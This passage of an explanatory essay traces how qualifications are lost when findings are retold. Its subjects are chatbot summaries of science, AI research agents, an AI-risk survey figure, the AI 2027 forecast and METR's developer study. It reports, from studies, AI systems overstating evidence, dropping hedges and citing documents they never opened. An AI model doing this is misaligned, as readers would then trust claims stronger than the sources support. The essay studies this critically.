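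They also compared 600 AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Because this is an odds ratio, general conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If half of the human summaries had one, for instance, 83% of the AI summaries would have one. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

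Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* soon reported this result without its scope limit, writing that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The human comparison covered 600 summaries, and none of them came from Llama.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may pick up the habit of exaggerating from human texts, and Peters suggests that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. A follow-up fits either explanation. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and chatbots how best to report a typical positive result. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective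 treatment" 52% of the time, while only 6% of people did. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "this study suggests".

The same study found that laypeople took general statements to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist may write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" with unstated limits in mind, and the public will miss those limits even if everyone copies the sentence exactly.

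### Newer models and repeated rewriting

Tests from 2026 show that the problem persists in models newer than those Peters and Chin-Yee used. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied expressions of doubt rather than scope. They had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. That model's judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did.

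Most models raised the certainty of findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, with some exceptions. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of them more certain and 24% less certain, while GPT-5.4 made 15% more certain and 31% less certain. In total, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings and GPT-5.4 changed 46%, compared with 24% for journalists writing about the same findings. The journalists weren't following the same instructions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

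Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but changes to radiology sentences continued to accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each round had carried a constant, independent 20% risk, the total would have reached 67%, so the risk was lower in later rounds. One likely reason is that only about half of the sentences were chosen because they expressed doubt, and the rest had little doubt to remove.

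Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested much longer chains in *Lost Before Translation*. They passed texts through 100 successive copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each to share the important parts with the next. In a made-up news story about library renovations, hedges were among the first details to disappear, typically within a single step, while the city's name always survived. But when they started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident, all ten moved towards the same moderately confident tone, so the tentative texts became bolder and the boldest became milder.

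So these chains remove most of the difference between well-supported and speculative claims, which hedges are meant to mark, but they don't simply push every claim towards certainty. People who read the texts at the end of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

Research agents search the web and combine many sources into long reports with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven of them in October 2026. On one set of questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents supported, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A model did the scoring, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. In one example,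 an agent dropped a scope limit and declared a whole class of models more efficient and less prone to overfitting. The sources supported the efficiency claim only in particular comparisons, and they reported more overfitting when data were scarce.

Some of these agents opened few of the documents they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were excerpts typically under 600 characters long. Similarly, a doctor who cited Porter and Jick's letter after reading only its title would have missed that the patients were in hospital.

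Giving the agents the full documents helped only modestly, as did telling them to match each claim to the strength and scope of the evidence, at least for Luna. Doing both cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Belem and colleagues had less success with prompts alone. When they told models to preserve certainty, the level of certainty still changed in about 40% of the rewritten sentences, though increases and decreases roughly balanced.

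Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. The later survey suggests this would do little to reduce trust, since people and chatbots, taken together, rated past-tense findings slightly more credible than general ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its wording is, because at zero the odds of a general conclusion fell by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty, so a user who lowers the temperature to preserve limits on scope might lose more hedges such as "may".

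In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI tools report how much a summary leaves out and how easily the reader can recover it. That would help readers who are willing to check. Most of the authors who cited Porter and Jick could have learned that the patients were in hospital by reading the letter's five sentences.

AI may also be reducing hedging in papers, and readers can't recover a hedge that a paper never contained. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. The timing fits AI-assisted writing, but a change in the field's writing habits could have produced the same decline.

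## Three claims about AI: a survey, a forecast and an experiment

### "Half of AI researchers"

On March 24, 2023, the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for criticizing social media, released *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by two of its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Its first takeaway is that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because people cannot control AI. Harris and Raskin compared this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers put the chance of a crash at 10%.

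The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked some of the respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which describes a larger repeat of the survey in 2023, reports that only 162 people answered this question in 2022.

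A median of 10% means that at least half of the 162 respondents answered 10% or more, so "half" and "10% or greater" are both correct for the respondents. But Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment and attributed the answers to AI researchers in general.

Disempowerment could mean a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Someone who answered 10% may have meant 2% for extinction and 8% for disempowerment, or the reverse, and the data don't show which. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. She adds that some evidence suggests literal extinction was a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some of them wrote in other risks. AI Impacts had guessed in an earlier post, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, that many of the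 "extremely bad" outcomes respondents foresaw were on the level of human extinction. The two remarks are compatible if "on the level of" includes disempowerment, but a reader who has seen only the word "extinction" wouldn't know that disempowerment might be included.

AI Impacts had already moved the clause to footnotes before Harris and Raskin used the figure. The main text of its August 2022 announcement, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, referred to "x-risk" from failing to control AI and to "human extinction from AI in general". Specialists lost little, because they also use "x-risk", short for existential risk, for permanent catastrophes other than extinction, but outsiders are more likely to read it as extinction.

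Harris and Raskin did know the full wording. On the day the talk came out, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in *The New York Times*, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They kept the disempowerment clause, in brackets, and wrote "half of those surveyed" instead of half of AI researchers. But they described those surveyed as over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. About 700 people did take the survey, but fewer than a quarter of them got this question, and AI Impacts had picked the participants for publishing at a conference, not for working at a leading company.

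The essay also attributed the risk to "future A.I. systems" and didn't mention a failure to control them. AI Impacts had asked 149 other people a similar question about "future AI advances" in general, and their median was 5%. The broader risk includes the narrower one, so it can't be smaller. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story may have seemed more plausible because it was easier to picture. The 2023 survey makes noise less likely, because the medians were again 10% and 5%, with 661 and 1,321 answers. So the 10% depends partly on the question's mention of control.

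One of the more careful retellings came from the presenter Lester Holt, in an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. He said that nearly half of the researchers in the survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fits the result of another question, on which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But Holt left out that AI Impacts had told respondents to assume, for that question, that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. Someone who doubts that such machines are possible could put the chance of disaster at 10% if they exist, but much lower overall.

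BroBible left the 10% itself out of its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, though the article quotes Harris giving the figure. Read literally, the headline is too weak, because only a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, so about three quarters thought it "could" happen. But most readers probably take "believe AI could cause" to mean that researchers expect extinction, or come close to expecting it.

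### Who answered, and does it matter?

The question had 162 answers because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. Some critics wrongly inferred that most respondents had skipped it. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A random subset adds noise but no bias. With 162 answers, chance could move the share who gave 10% or more by about eight percentage points in either direction.

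The 83% who never replied are a more serious problem. The true share would be about 9% instead of half if all of them would have answered below 10%, and about 91% if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't work out the true share from the response rate alone.

Grace's best evidence comes from people in the 2023 survey who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong reason to take a survey because of its subject, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The invitation also didn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. This is a good defence of the claim that the median researcher gives at least 5%, but a weaker one of Harris and Raskin's 10%, which came from the one version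 of the question with the higher median.

Other complaints concern the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published after the 2023 results, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. He objected that respondents had to assume in some of them that machines will outperform humans at everything. This is true of the question behind NBC's version but not of the one behind Harris and Raskin's. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.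 Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they see an existential risk.

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters and that small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. In another team's study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Grace responds in the FAQ that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once.

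The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and a response rate of 15%. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The top figure must come from the question about control, since only that one had a median of 10%. The numbers in Harris and Raskin's claim held up well in this sample, which was four times as large. But the later survey used the same wording about disempowerment, so its results don't justify leaving disempowerment out of the claim.

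The new results also changed as they spread. Scientific American describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on the theme that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines presented the median as a shared opinion, but one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome and many others gave it almost none. A Gizmodo picture caption instead understated the agreement, saying that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance, when about half did on the question the caption described. The caption also left out disempowerment.

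In a newer survey, researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a reassuring answer in the rest of its title, that the survey "suggests not". But the London survey measured what researchers put first, not whether they were concerned about the rest. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and still worry most about misinformation. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet available when Grace wrote the FAQ.

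Grace wrote the FAQ mainly to answer people who undervalued the survey, and her concession about "extinction" comes near the end, in a list of limitations. AI Impacts lists the *New York Times* essay among notable citations of the 2022 survey without correcting its description of the respondents. Listing a citation isn't endorsing it, and the FAQ does correct the most important omission, two and a half years later, even if a suspicious reader could see advanced motte-and-bailey in this.

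### A forecast with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how AI might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now leads the group, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In their scenario, an AI company automates coding in early 2027, uses this to speed up its own research, and has systems far more capable than any human within about a year.

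Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the crucial advances, but they thought the chance of those advances coming by then was no more than 50%. At publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was some years later.

The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median year, and the difference is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 30%. The median year is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. If this forecaster writes a story in which the event happens in 2027, the real event will probably come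 later or not at all, and that won't show that the forecast was bad.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". His earlier forecast had also been uncertain, and the new one was about two years later. A reader who took the scenario's title, *AI 2027*, as the earlier forecast would think it had moved by three years and that he had abandoned a confident prediction.

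The authors added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. In January 2026 they published a longer correction of the news reports.

The authors may be partly to blame. Schubert's warning about unhedged titles clearly applies to "AI 2027", since most people who hear of the scenario will never open its pages on forecasting methods. In their defence, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, though it slipped to 2028 before they finished. A scenario also needs dates, and it is useful largely because readers can compare it with events. These points explain the title well enough, but not why the note about medians had to wait until late 2025, when it takes up only a couple of sentences and doesn't spoil the story. The delay looks more like a failure to foresee the misreading than a wish for it,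 though I know of no evidence that would settle the matter.

In spring 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier again. Their revisions in both directions are relevant to whether the scenario will come true, but not to whether people reported it faithfully. Even if AI does automate its own research in 2027, it will be wrong to say the authors confidently predicted this in 2025.

### An experiment with programmers

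The third claim drifted towards doubt about AI. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It had recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

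Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But the tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been trivial or about twice the headline figure.

METR's title follows Schubert's advice about titles almost exactly by limiting the finding to early-2025 AI and experienced open-source developers. METR also published a list of conclusions that the study does not support. One is that AI fails to speed up most software developers; METR did not claim that the 16 in the study were typical. The others are that AI doesn't help in other kinds of work, that future systems won't speed up these same developers, and that nobody could get better results from the existing tools by using them differently.

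Reuters kept some of the qualifications in its headline, "AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds". Within days, The Register, a technology news site, reported that AI coding tools make developers slower, and in conversation the claim became "AI slows programmers down". Both versions leave out the developers' experience, their familiarity with the projects and the date of the experiment. They also replace the past tense with the present, which makes an experimental result sound like a general fact, as chatbots often did in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

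The lost limits matter here because there are good reasons to expect a different result elsewhere. Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows the code and what the other maintainers will accept, so an assistant has less to offer and more ways to get things wrong. A newcomer to the same code might gain a lot. The limit to early 2025 was also bound to matter more as the models improved.

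METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers returning from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

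METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than these figures suggest. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment left out much of the gain. METR considered the data too unreliable for a precise answer and began redesigning the study, but it believed AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

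The follow-up suggests that "AI slows programmers down" is a poor guide to 2026, though it doesn't refute the 2025 result, which concerned older tools. The retelling was already unfaithful in July 2025, regardless of what the follow-up later found, because the first experiment had tested only 16 people on projects they knew well.
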